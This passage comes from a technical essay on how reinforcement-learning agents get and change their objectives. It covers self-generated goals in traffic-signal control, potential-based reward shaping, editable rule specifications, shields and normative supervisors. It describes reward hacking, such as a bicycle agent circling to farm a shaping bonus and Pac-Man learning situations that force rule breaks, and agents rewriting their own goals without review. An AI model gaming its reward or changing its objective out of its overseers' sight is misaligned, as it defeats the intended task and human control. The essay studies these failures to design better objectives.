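Even on this reading, the reward has no upper bound and is undefined when V returns exactly to its old value. If V is an average queue length that used to be 10, a queue of 10.1 gives a reward of 10, a queue of 10.01 gives 100, and a queue of exactly 10 means dividing by zero. If the agent added R′ to its ordinary reward, tiny differences near the old state could outweigh everything else. Using 1/(1 + D) instead would cap the reward at 1.

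That change wouldn't fix a second flaw. The agent also loses reward when things get better than they used to be. An empty road is 10 vehicles away from the old state and earns 0.1, while a queue of 11 earns 1. If the trigger was a jam clearing, the agent treats the jam as "normal" and tries to return to it. The belief labels could prevent this, since they distinguish improvement from deterioration, but the goal-generation algorithm doesn't use them that way.

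The agent also probably doesn't need a new goal in a traffic jam. If a controller is rewarded for cutting waiting times, its reward already favors a queue of 12 over one of 49. The original goal is inadequate when an ambulance arrives, but the similarity reward R′ does little to help if V counts only vehicles. The best argument for R′ in a traffic jam is that a controller with no experience of such a long queue may not know which action will shorten it, and a simple extra signal could help it reach its original goal.

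Some changes are also permanent. If the city closes a lane for good, a queue of 10 may no longer be possible, and an agent that puts R′ first will keep trying to reach it. An agent that looked for an explanation might discover the closure and choose a goal that takes it into account.

### The traffic-signal experiments

Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani (2022) introduced the method as the Automatic Goal Generation Model in *Using ontology to guide reinforcement learning agents in unseen situations* and tried it on traffic lights. They compared it with three standard learning algorithms: Q-learning; SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next; and Deep Q-Network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. They report that the model did better than all three in unseen situations and about as well in familiar ones.

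The thesis contains a larger set of experiments in SUMO, a program that simulates traffic vehicle by vehicle. The first network is an artificial grid, 750 metres square, with 16 junctions. An agent at each junction decides every five seconds whether to keep or switch the lights, and its reward is the reduction in the vehicles' total waiting time. Each simulation covers 1,000 seconds of traffic, and the results are averages over ten runs.

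Ghanadbashi tested the controllers under several difficult conditions. In some runs, the controllers could not observe the waiting times of half the vehicles, or received inaccurate ones. In others, ambulances, fuel trucks and trailers joined the ordinary traffic at a rate of three or five every two minutes. A separate congestion scenario had lines of more than ten vehicles at every other junction.

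The thesis summarizes its traffic results as a fall in average waiting time of 9% to 33% for ordinary vehicles and 31% to 72% for emergency vehicles. The emergency range matches the average reductions for ambulances on the grid when special vehicles arrive at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the average reductions are 41% to 85%. The range for ordinary vehicles is harder to reconcile with the detailed results, which show average reductions of 61% with hidden waiting times and 65% with inaccurate ones.

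The averages also hide large differences between the algorithms. The next table shows how much the ontology-based methods reduced ambulances' waiting time. A minus sign means the ambulances waited longer.

| Where special vehicles appear | Arrivals per two minutes | Q-learning | SARSA | DQN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | 3 | 1% | 96% | 98% | 65% |
| Parallel roads | 5 | 45% | 60% | 79% | 61% |
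| Intersecting roads | 3 | −12% | 82% | 52% | 41% |
| Intersecting roads | 5 | 53% | 78% | −37% | 31% |
| Random roads | 3 | 67% | 92% | 95% | 85% |
| Random roads | 5 | 35% | 91% | 91% | 72% |
| Random roads, half of waiting times hidden | 5 | 50% | 97% | 64% | 70% |
| Random roads, half of waiting times inaccurate | 5 | 31% | 90% | 66% | 62% |

Ambulances generally did much better, though they did worse in two of the table's cells. Other vehicles sometimes did worse as a result. With Q-learning, trailers on random roads waited 82% longer when special vehicles arrived at the higher rate. Ghanadbashi attributes the differences between vehicle types to the controllers favouring the road with the most important vehicles, since trailers rank below ambulances and fuel trucks.

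The thesis gives p-values for the last two rows of the table and for the other vehicles in those scenarios. Twelve of the 24 comparisons are significant, including five of the six for ambulances but only three of the twelve for fuel trucks and trailers. Those three are all with SARSA.

### How much goal change explains

The grid experiment combined goal generation with several other methods, which probably account for most of the gains. When a controller couldn't observe how long a vehicle had been waiting, it used the time since the lights last changed as an estimate. When its data were noisy, it sampled stationary vehicles more often than moving ones. For ambulances, it added a reward bonus for actions that helped important vehicles. None of these methods requires a new goal, so the ambulance figures are mainly evidence for the bonus, even though the thesis uses an ambulance to illustrate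 why agents need to create new goals.

The controllers with the ontology used goal generation when there was congestion. They beat the baselines here too, but Ghanadbashi notes that they performed worse than in the more complex scenario with special vehicles on random roads. The thesis gives no p-values for congestion on the grid.

The controllers also handled congestion differently from the formula. When a rule in the ontology identifies a road as congested, the agent tries to get the stationary vehicles on it moving. This avoids rewarding a jam for staying the same, but it is not a general measure of similarity to an earlier state. Someone who knew about traffic jams wrote the rule before the simulation began, so the congestion was new only to the learning algorithm. As printed, the rule counts a road as congested if even one vehicle on it is stationary, so a car waiting at a red light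 would be enough. Ghanadbashi has published the code for the grid, so anyone reusing the method can check what the controllers actually computed.

The thesis's second network is more realistic. It covers about a square kilometre of central Dublin, with 29 sets of traffic lights and nearly 1,500 vehicles during a simulated morning rush hour. Compared with DQN alone, the ontology-based methods reduced average waiting time by 9% to 14% in the four scenarios. One of these involved an accident that closed a road, and there the average wait fell from 141 to 123 seconds. (The p-values for this scenario are identical on all four measures to those for hidden waiting times, which looks like a copying error.)

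In the Dublin network, the controllers kept the same goal after the accident, without using goal generation, and still reduced waiting times. They responded by spending part of their exploration time on actions that favour the most important concepts. An earlier conference paper from the group, *An ontology-based intelligent traffic signal control model* (2021), provides similar evidence. Its scenarios also included unexpected traffic events, and it attributes shorter waits with all three learning algorithms to better observations.

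The 2022 study is better evidence for goal change because, according to the thesis, it combined goal generation only with the ontology-based description of the agent's observations. But it compared this combination with ordinary learning algorithms, not with controllers that had the same ontology and a fixed goal. The published results therefore do not show whether changing the goal helps beyond giving the agent more information about the traffic.

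### Setting the thresholds

Ghanadbashi acknowledges that defining the thresholds is one of the method's main challenges. For a similar threshold elsewhere in the model, Ghanadbashi recommends analysing past data and trying several values to balance sensitivity and stability. This is reasonable, but past data mostly reflect how much traffic varies on ordinary days and are less informative about events that have never happened.

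A hypothetical example shows why the threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the change in a junction's queue from one step to the next is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of five vehicles. Ordinary variation would exceed a threshold of 15 vehicles only 0.27% of the time, but an agent that checks every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour, so it would have about two false alarms an hour. A network of 16 junctions would have about 31. Raising the threshold to 20 vehicles would reduce this to fewer than one an hour, but the agents would then ignore a sudden jump of 18.

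The harm from a false alarm depends on which goal the agent switches to. If a faulty sensor reports an ambulance, the controller may hold up a busy road needlessly, though only until the mistake becomes clear. If no rule fits and the agent falls back on the similarity reward, it may spend its time undoing a harmless change. In the factory, a false alarm could make the agent abandon an urgent order halfway through. Missing a real event can be worse, as when an ambulance has to wait behind a red light.

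A single limit for the whole network is therefore unlikely to be right. A designer might accept frequent false alarms near a hospital, where missing an ambulance could lead to a death and an unnecessary green light delays a few drivers by half a minute. The balance would be different on a quiet industrial road. The agent's own actions also affect the queues and rewards that the triggers measure, so it may be able to set off the triggers or avoid them. In the published method, people choose the limits, and the agent uses them to decide when its goal no longer fits the situation.

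## Keeping the objective fixed and using knowledge only as guidance

In the more conservative view, people write the objective in advance, and domain knowledge may speed up learning but must not change what counts as success. This rules out anything like the state similarity reward R′, which can replace an agent's original reward.

Agents often need guidance. For example, if a robot earns a reward only when it delivers a part, nearly all its early attempts earn nothing, and it cannot tell which ones were promising. Designers usually address this with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for signs of progress. The problem is that the agent then maximises the total reward, including the extra rewards.

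### Riding in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. A move between positions in either direction gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). A bicycle that goes straight from the first position to the goal earns a total of 97.

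If we now add a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions, the straight ride earns 106. But a move forward and a move back, which together used to earn −2, now earn 1. A bicycle that does this a thousand times before finishing earns 1,106, and it could always earn more by going back and forth once more.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

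F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer picks.

In the bicycle example, suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so the total reward for going forward and back returns to -2. The last step loses 9, which brings the total for the straight ride back to 97.

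To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards along a path of three steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. On a path of n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, and it approaches zero if the agent runs forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because most real agents never find the best policy.

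In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give the condition on final states as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length. Without this condition, a workshop robot that ended its shift holding a part could keep some of the extra reward for carrying it, so it might fetch parts it had no time to deliver.

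Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change, except rescaling the whole reward, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Any such bonus will mislead the agent in some environment, though not in every one.

A plain bonus can also cause harm without creating a loop. With γ at 0.9, the workshop robot from earlier does best by using the far store. This table shows its return up to the first delivery.

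| Reward | Near store | Far store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the delivery | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus 1 for picking up a part | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| The same as the first row, plus F with a potential of 1 while carrying a part | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The plain bonus for picking up a part makes the robot wrongly choose the near store, because the bonus arrives earlier there. With the potential, the robot gains 0.9 when it picks up a part, loses 0.1 on each step it carries the part, and loses 1 on delivery. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero for both stores.

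As a result, the robot's reward at the moment of delivery is 1 − 1 = 0. This doesn't change the best policy, but the robot may take longer to learn that delivering is worthwhile. Müller and Kudenko deal with this by capping the potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

A potential helps most when it is close to the return that an optimal policy would earn from each state. With a perfect potential, the agent could pick the best action by looking one step ahead. Writing one would require already having solved the problem, so in practice people use rough estimates. Klassen describes an estimate from the 1999 experiments, for a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential was the negative of the approximate number of steps to the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8.

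### Common sense in an adventure game

Ramachandran's *Using Common Sense for Decision Making in an Adventure Game* (2007) is an early attempt to get a potential from a general store of knowledge. The knowledge comes from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts written in nearly ordinary English. The agent is locked in a dungeon with a key and a banana, and it escapes by finding the key and opening the door.

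The program first identifies which game features tend to change when the agent earns a high reward, in this case the open door. It then searches ConceptNet for other features that could lead to this one, and finds that having a key is relevant to opening a door, with a score of 0.38. The potential of a state is the sum of the scores of the relevant features it contains, so holding the key raises the potential.

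Ramachandran warns that a plain reward for picking up the key might teach the agent to pick it up and drop it repeatedly. If the reward is based on a potential instead, dropping the key cancels the gain from picking it up. This shaping cut learning time by roughly 60%, both in the dungeon and in a second game about finding a flashlight and its batteries.

The designer's reward makes the open door valuable, and ConceptNet supplies only the connection between doors and keys. This differs from the Dublin method because ConceptNet has no label that marks keys as good.

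In a related experiment, Ramachandran used the same scores as starting values for a planning algorithm that already knew the rules of the game, but they hardly helped. He attributes this to the algorithm soon overwriting its starting values, whereas shaping persists. That explanation is probably incomplete, because *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites a proof by Wiewiora that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to giving a Q-learning agent the potentials as its starting estimates. The more important difference may be that the planner already knew how the game worked, while the learner had to find out.

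### Updating the knowledge while the agent learns

The original theorem assumes that the potential never changes. That would be a serious restriction for an agent whose ontology grows. Devlin and Kudenko removed it by adding the time of each visit to the formula:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The potentials can change at any time, provided that when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the same value it added when the agent arrived. Suppose the bicycle reaches a position whose potential is 3, and an update then lowers that potential to 1. The program must still subtract 3 when the bicycle leaves. If it subtracted 1, the agent would keep an extra 2, and the proof would fail.

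Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 on every step and earned 100 at the goal. In one version, each state it entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, so they encouraged the agent to walk away from it. The potentials never settled down, but the agents still learned the 41-step route across 100 repetitions. They took longer than an agent without shaping, as one would expect with unhelpful potentials. Until then, a common opinion was that an agent's behaviour could not settle until its reward stopped changing.

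This answers part of the Dublin group's case for changing rewards at run time. If the agent learns a new fact about where parts are likely to be, people can add it to the potential immediately, without changing the objective. Müller and Kudenko do something similar during training by showing pairs of images to a vision-language model, an AI model that handles pictures and text, and asking which image is closer to a stated goal. They use the answers to train the potential, and after each update the program recalculates the extra rewards in the agent's stored experience. The model's mistakes should only slow learning, so they can use small, cheap models.

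The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn side by side, as they do in the Dublin group's simulated network of 16 junctions. Shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents earn 10 if they coordinate, lose 10 if they try and fail, and earn 5 if they play safe. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they did so more often. The potentials happened to help by changing how the agents explored, and other potentials or another game might have made coordination less frequent.

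Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists stored experience and reward rescaling among the features of modern training methods that put conditions on the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) uses shaping to train AI agents that call tools, but its training process rescales rewards across groups of attempts. The paper therefore treats the theorem as an argument that the design is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole system.

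Basing the potential on what the agent observes instead of the true state is perhaps less of a worry than it seems. *The Mechanism Matters* cautions that this could in principle change the optimal policy. But however the program calculates the potential, the terms cancel along any path as long as each value enters once on arrival and once on departure. Poor observations are more likely to make the guidance useless than dangerous.

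### The efficiency bonus in OntoDeM

OntoDeM, the larger model from Ghanadbashi's thesis, includes a method called "reward augmentation", which the thesis presents as a kind of reward shaping. The agent receives

r′ = r + e

where r is its ordinary reward and e is the "efficiency rate" of its action. To get e, the agent divides the values that the action changes by the values that it observed beforehand, with both sums weighted by the importance of the concepts involved. An action is efficient if it changes a lot and requires few observations.

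This is not potential-based shaping, because e is not the difference between the new state's score and the old state's score, and no later step subtracts the bonus. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that if an extra reward depends on the action and does not cancel along the path, the total depends on the whole sequence of actions, and the optimal policy may change.

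In a constructed example, a main road has 20 vehicles waiting, and a green light would let 12 of them through. A side road has 4 vehicles waiting, and a green light would clear them all. All vehicles have the same weight, and the designer's reward is 0.01 per vehicle cleared. Each action has its own count of observations, as in the thesis's formula.

| Green light for | r | e | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
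| Main road | 0.12 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Side road | 0.04 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.04 |

On this decision alone, the bonus reverses the designer's preference. The reversal gets worse as the main road fills up. With 40 vehicles waiting and the same 12 getting through, e falls to 0.30.

Even without a guarantee, the bonus may have done no harm in the Dublin experiments. It probably did what Ghanadbashi wanted for ambulances, because the importance weights in e gave them priority. A potential could not have given them priority, because it would have left the best policy the same as under the ordinary reward, which treats all vehicles alike. So the bonus may have worked because it changed the objective. A defender of fixed objectives would say that the weights belong in the reward itself, where people can see how many minutes of car drivers' time the system will trade for one minute of an ambulance's.

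The belief labels could also serve as guidance. Suppose a factory's reward is 1 for each order finished on time, and the potential is minus the total waiting time in the queue, suitably scaled. The label on waiting time would then speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether it was helpful. The missing weights would matter much less, because every choice of weights leaves the best policy unchanged. The published factory test did not include this.

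### Writing the objective from a model of the task

Structured knowledge can also help people write the objective before the agent starts, as in the goal models of Chan and colleagues. In their main example, a rover has to park itself. The developers divide the task into a tree of smaller goals until a sensor can measure each one, and every measurement becomes a number from 0 to 1. They weight each branch, and a program turns the tree into a single formula, which the rover tries to minimise. Avoiding collisions has a weight of 3, which is 55% of the total because the other three main branches have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5.

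Unlike the Dublin labels, the tree can hold a weight for the relative importance of each aim, though people still have to choose the numbers. Chan and colleagues call adjusting these weights "reward shaping", which is confusing because new weights, unlike a potential, can change the best policy. They show how to build the formula but do not report training a rover with it.

The formula also appears to contain a mistake. The rover detects nearby objects with a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. Each sensor gives a penalty when something is close, and the formula uses the smaller of the two. Because fog makes the LiDAR less reliable, the example multiplies its penalty by 0.3. If the radar detects an obstacle and gives a penalty of 0.9, but the LiDAR misses it and gives 0, this part of the formula comes to 0. The less reliable sensor's reading cancels the radar's penalty,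 and the rover isn't penalized until it touches the obstacle. A reader who checks the tree carefully can find this before training, which is a fair argument for writing objectives in this form.

Illanes and colleagues generate reward machines from a symbolic planning model, which is a list of high-level actions with the conditions and effects of each. In the workshop, the model might contain "take a part" and "deliver a part", the second of which requires the agent to have a part. A person states the goal, a planner finds a sequence of actions that achieves it, and a program turns the sequence into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the last step. If the order of some steps doesn't matter, as when a robot has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, the machine accepts any order that works.

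The agent first practises short skills, such as fetching coffee, and then learns when to use each one. It may choose only skills that advance the machine. In tests on an office grid and a grid based on Minecraft, agents with this restriction did well on new tasks after very little training. Standard methods needed up to ten times as many steps to reach comparable results.

Here the model does more than guide the agent, because the reward is for completing the plan. A robot that achieved the goal by a route missing from the model might earn nothing. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use planning knowledge more cautiously. They turn it into a potential, so an agent that finds a better route than the plan keeps its full reward. Limiting the agent's choice of actions doesn't give this protection, because it may exclude an action that the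 best policy needs. *The Mechanism Matters* compares the two approaches when the knowledge is faulty.

### When the requirements change

A potential is safe because it cannot change which policy is best. The Dublin group can fairly object that sometimes the best policy has to change. Suppose the workshop robot can deliver a part to one bench on the seventh step, for a return of 0.53, or to a second bench on the ninth, for 0.43. The foreman then decides that deliveries to the second bench count double, which would raise the return for that trip to 0.86. If this decision is encoded only in the potential, the robot may try the second bench more often at first, but it will eventually learn to go to the first bench.

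The natural reply is that the foreman has changed the objective, so the change should go through the same checks as the original. Someone writes a new reward, other people review it, and the robot trains on it in simulation before using it at work. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which developers handle new requirements by revising the goal model and regenerating the reward, but they do not discuss who should approve the revision.

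This is a good reply when there is time for checks. A factory that changes its priorities twice a year can spend a week on them. But an agent that has to respond within seconds, such as an ambulance at a red light, cannot wait for checks, so it needs an objective that already covers the case.

A fixed objective can use general terms, so designers can prepare for more than the objection suggests. A reward might give "emergency vehicles" ten times as much weight as other vehicles and leave the agent to look up which vehicles those are. If the city later introduces motorcycles that carry blood to hospitals, someone adds them to the ontology as emergency vehicles, and the agent can give them priority without a new reward.

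However, the shaping theorem does not cover this use of the ontology. The reward now depends on the list of emergency vehicles, so adding taxis to that list changes the objective even if the reward formula stays the same. To keep the objective fixed, people would have to review changes to the list as carefully as changes to the formula, while updates that affect only the potential could be applied immediately.

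## Letting people edit the rules and preferences while the agent runs

Reviewing a new reward and training an agent on it can take days, while an agent that writes its own reward skips the review. To avoid both problems, some researchers design agents that consult a readable specification of the rules and preferences before each action. When the requirements change, a person edits the specification, and the agent should behave differently from its next step, ideally without further training.

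### Editable specifications

Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) argue for letting people edit an agent's rules and preferences while it runs in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*. They argue that many deployed agents fail because the requirements have changed, even though the world works as it did before. For example, using a tool may now require a supervisor's approval. A person can state such a change in one sentence, whereas retraining is expensive and makes the results hard to interpret, because the agent's new behaviour may come from an accident of the new training data.

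They propose a specification in the form of a knowledge graph with three parts:

G = (Ψ, C, P)

- Ψ contains applicability rules, which describe when an action makes sense. For example, only dishwasher-safe items belong in the dishwasher.
- C contains hard constraints. C(s, a, G) is 1 if action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- P contains soft preferences, such as avoiding noise at night. They give each action a cost c of zero or more.

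Every decision then takes six steps:

1. Retrieve the current specification.
2. Remove all forbidden actions.
3. Compute the reward r − λc, where λ sets how much the preferences count.
4. Optionally, encode the graph as numbers that the policy can take as input.
5. Choose one of the remaining actions with the policy.
6. Carry it out and observe the new state.

Khandelwal and colleagues prefer a graph to a rulebook written in ordinary language because a program can't reliably enforce ambiguous sentences. A graph can also store who made each edit and when.

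### Three edits for the workshop robot

To see what each kind of edit does, suppose the workshop robot treats a whole trip as one action. Its trained policy picks the far store 90% of the time, picks the near store 8%, and waits 2%.

The foreman closes the far store for repairs and adds a constraint. Step 2 removes that trip, and the software scales up the other probabilities so they add up to 1. The robot now picks the near store 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time. It obeys the constraint immediately, which is the proposal's great strength, but it waits ten times as often as before. Training put little pressure on the policy to rank these two actions correctly, because it rarely used either. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do badly after an edit that removes many of its options, and they suggest limited retraining.

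If the robot is already inside the far store when the foreman closes it, every available action might break the constraint. That would leave no permitted actions for the formula to rank, and the proposal doesn't specify what happens next.

Suppose the far trip passes an office and the foreman would like less noise there. A preference edit gives the far trip a penalty of 1 and the near trip a penalty of 0.

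| λ | Near store | Far store | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.53 | far |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.43 | far |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.33 | near |

A λ below about 0.14 leaves the best choice unchanged, and a larger one changes it for every trip. Khandelwal and colleagues say the direction of a preference edit's effect is predictable, which is fair, but the foreman can't choose a sensible λ without knowing roughly what the two trips are worth.

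Step 3 of the decision loop computes a new reward, but step 5 uses a policy trained on the old one. Unless the policy has learned to respond to the encoded graph in step 4, the robot will keep going past the office until someone retrains the policy.

Khandelwal and colleagues mention reweighting the permitted actions directly as an alternative. For example, the software could subtract λc from the robot's estimate of each action's value. This gives the right answer in the table, but it can fail when the cost comes later. Suppose the robot chooses one step at a time, λ is 0.3, and only the fourth step towards the far store is noisy. A retrained robot would value the far trip at 0.53 − 0.3 × 0.9³, or 0.31, and go to the near store. Without retraining, the robot sees no cost in the first three steps, so it sets off for the far store. When it reaches the office, carrying on is worth 0.73 − 0.30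 = 0.43 and going back to the near store is worth only 0.28, so it continues past the office.

The paper cites the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues as a reason to expect that such edits will have controlled effects. The theorem offers little support here, because λc is not a difference between potentials. The foreman also wants the edit to change the best policy, whereas the theorem is about added rewards that leave it unchanged.

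Finally, the foreman might add an applicability rule that the far store is only for heavy parts. Nothing enforces the rules in Ψ. They can influence the policy through the encoding in step 4, but their effect depends on what the policy has learned about similar rules. If the robot has to obey the rule, the foreman must make it a constraint.

Even a constraint fails if its terms don't match what the agent can observe. One of the paper's examples limits the force a gripper may use on fragile items. If the robot cannot tell which items are fragile, the condition may never apply, so the edit may have no effect. Khandelwal and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for their guarantees that symbols reliably match observations.

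They report no experiment but propose one that would measure an agent's success immediately after an edit, count its violations and track its recovery with different amounts of retraining. Some older work already provides similar measurements.

### Shields

The enforcement in step 2 comes from shielding, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions. Engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and supply a rough model of the environment. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can always stay safe. The shield then allows only actions that are sure to keep the agent in those states.

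One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. An open valve can add up to 2 litres a second, and once opened, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A rule that checked only the next second would allow opening it at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow in the second after that. Khandelwal's C(s, a, G) evaluates one action in one state, so the person who writes a constraint must work out the later effects, or a program must do it for them.

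In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. A shield can also correct an agent that has stopped learning, so engineers could add one to a system already in use.

The algorithm computes a shield in advance, so a new rule requires a new shield. Computing the shield for the water tank took less than a second, so a person could edit a rule of that size and enforce it almost immediately. The safety guarantee depends on the model of the environment, since a shield based on a wrong model may permit a dangerous action or block a useful one.

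### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt influences an agent through rewards instead of blocking its actions. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which is named after a device in *Star Wars*. The bolt belongs to an authority separate from the agent and has its own sensors. It gives the agent extra reward when the sequence of events satisfies a rule, and supplies a signal that tracks progress towards satisfying it, much like the state of a reward machine.

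They tested this in the video game Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball. The agent could observe the paddle and the ball. The bolt could also observe the bricks, and it rewarded the agent for clearing the columns from left to right. Two agents with different abilities learned to do this with the same bolt. The authority doesn't need to understand how an agent represents the world, which is useful when different organisations build the agent and set the rules. But each agent had to learn a new policy, so a bolt doesn't let people change the rules without retraining.

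Rewarding obedience can also backfire, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. In their example, a merchant gathers goods to sell at a market, and a rule forbids cutting wood. The restraining bolt gives a reward at every step as long as the merchant hasn't broken the rule. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this reward must be above 103 to stop the merchant from cutting wood. But if it is above 60, the merchant gets more reward by lingering in a bandit area than by going to market, so no size of reward makes it both obey the rule and go to market. They suggest punishing violations instead, so that an agent can't gain reward merely by not breaking rules.

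In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan made restraining bolts easier to edit by having the agent learn a separate estimate of future violations for each rule. The agent multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results to its estimate of ordinary reward. A person can switch off a rule by setting its weight to zero and switch it back on by restoring the weight. If the rules don't conflict, a policy that is optimal for every rule has the lowest possible discounted number of violations. If they do conflict, the method uses an order of priority.

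This comes close to letting people edit preferences with immediate effect, but they can only switch rules that the agent has already learned. The switch may also be imperfect, because the agent learned its estimates under the old weights and they may be somewhat wrong for its behaviour after a change.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) warn that strict priorities can cause trouble in more complicated settings. An agent that always runs some risk of breaking its most important rule may neglect everything else to reduce that risk slightly. They therefore let a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a tiny loss on a major one. Their agents use neural networks, which can handle far more states than a table. The 2025 method for calculating weights doesn't scale that far, so they search for suitable punishments by trial.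 The punishments are part of a single reward, so changing one would presumably require more training.

### Normative supervisors

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group in Vienna, describes the design that comes closest to a working editable specification. The supervisor is a program that receives the agent's current state and possible actions, and uses a theorem prover to work out which actions the rules allow. The agent's policy then picks the best of these. People can edit the rules without changing the policy.

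If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". It scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates. This fills the gap in Khandelwal's formula, although the score gives trivial and vital rules equal weight. The supervisor also records each violation, so people can see what happened and revise the rules.

The test used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. "Power pellets" let the player eat the ghosts for extra points, but a "vegan" rule forbade eating ghosts. In 100 games, the supervisor reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.7 to zero.

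Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran larger tests for *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, with 1,000 games for each set of rules. These are the results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
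| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the whole area around each power pellet | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The first two edits worked well. Pac-Man ate only a few ghosts under the vegan rule, mostly when he was trapped between two of them. The prover was also fast, taking about a millisecond for an ordinary decision and 46 milliseconds when no action complied.

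The fourth row shows how much a reasonable-looking edit can reduce performance. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, but its policy often recommended moving towards one. When the supervisor blocked the move, the next-best action was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could then stay stuck until a ghost caught it. The workshop robot that waits too often has the same kind of problem. In the terms of Khandelwal's proposed experiment, the agent had no violations but very little success.

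Another edit allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had eaten one. In 1,000 games it broke the vegan rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain rule. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points taught Pac-Man to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. This is plausible, since such a permission can give a learning agent a reason to break the rule the first time. However, the rise from 43 to 55 is small enough to be chance. If their explanation is right, Pac-Man also learned partly with the rules in force, so the tests may not show exactly what happens when someone edits the rules of a fully trained agent.

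Neufeld and colleagues (2026) review newer methods that search for the smallest change to a policy's decisions that would make it comply with the rules. These "policy fixes" now work with neural networks, but they need an abstract model of the environment and cover only one type of obligation.

### Requirements for self-adaptive software

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with programs that reconfigure themselves while running. *RELAX* (2009), by Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, introduced a language for stating which requirements must always hold and which can be relaxed. An engineer can write that a system should do something "as early as possible" instead of setting a fixed deadline. The program can then adapt within limits that people have set in advance.

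*ARRoW* (Garcia Paucar and Bencomo, 2019) goes further by using evidence from the running system to reassess the weights of competing requirements, such as reliability and cost. This helps when the original weights were based on assumptions that turn out to be wrong. But the software makes the change itself, so ARRoW is closer to the Dublin group's approach than to a foreman editing a rule. A designer who wanted to keep control could have the software propose new weights and wait for approval.

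### What people can edit in an ontology

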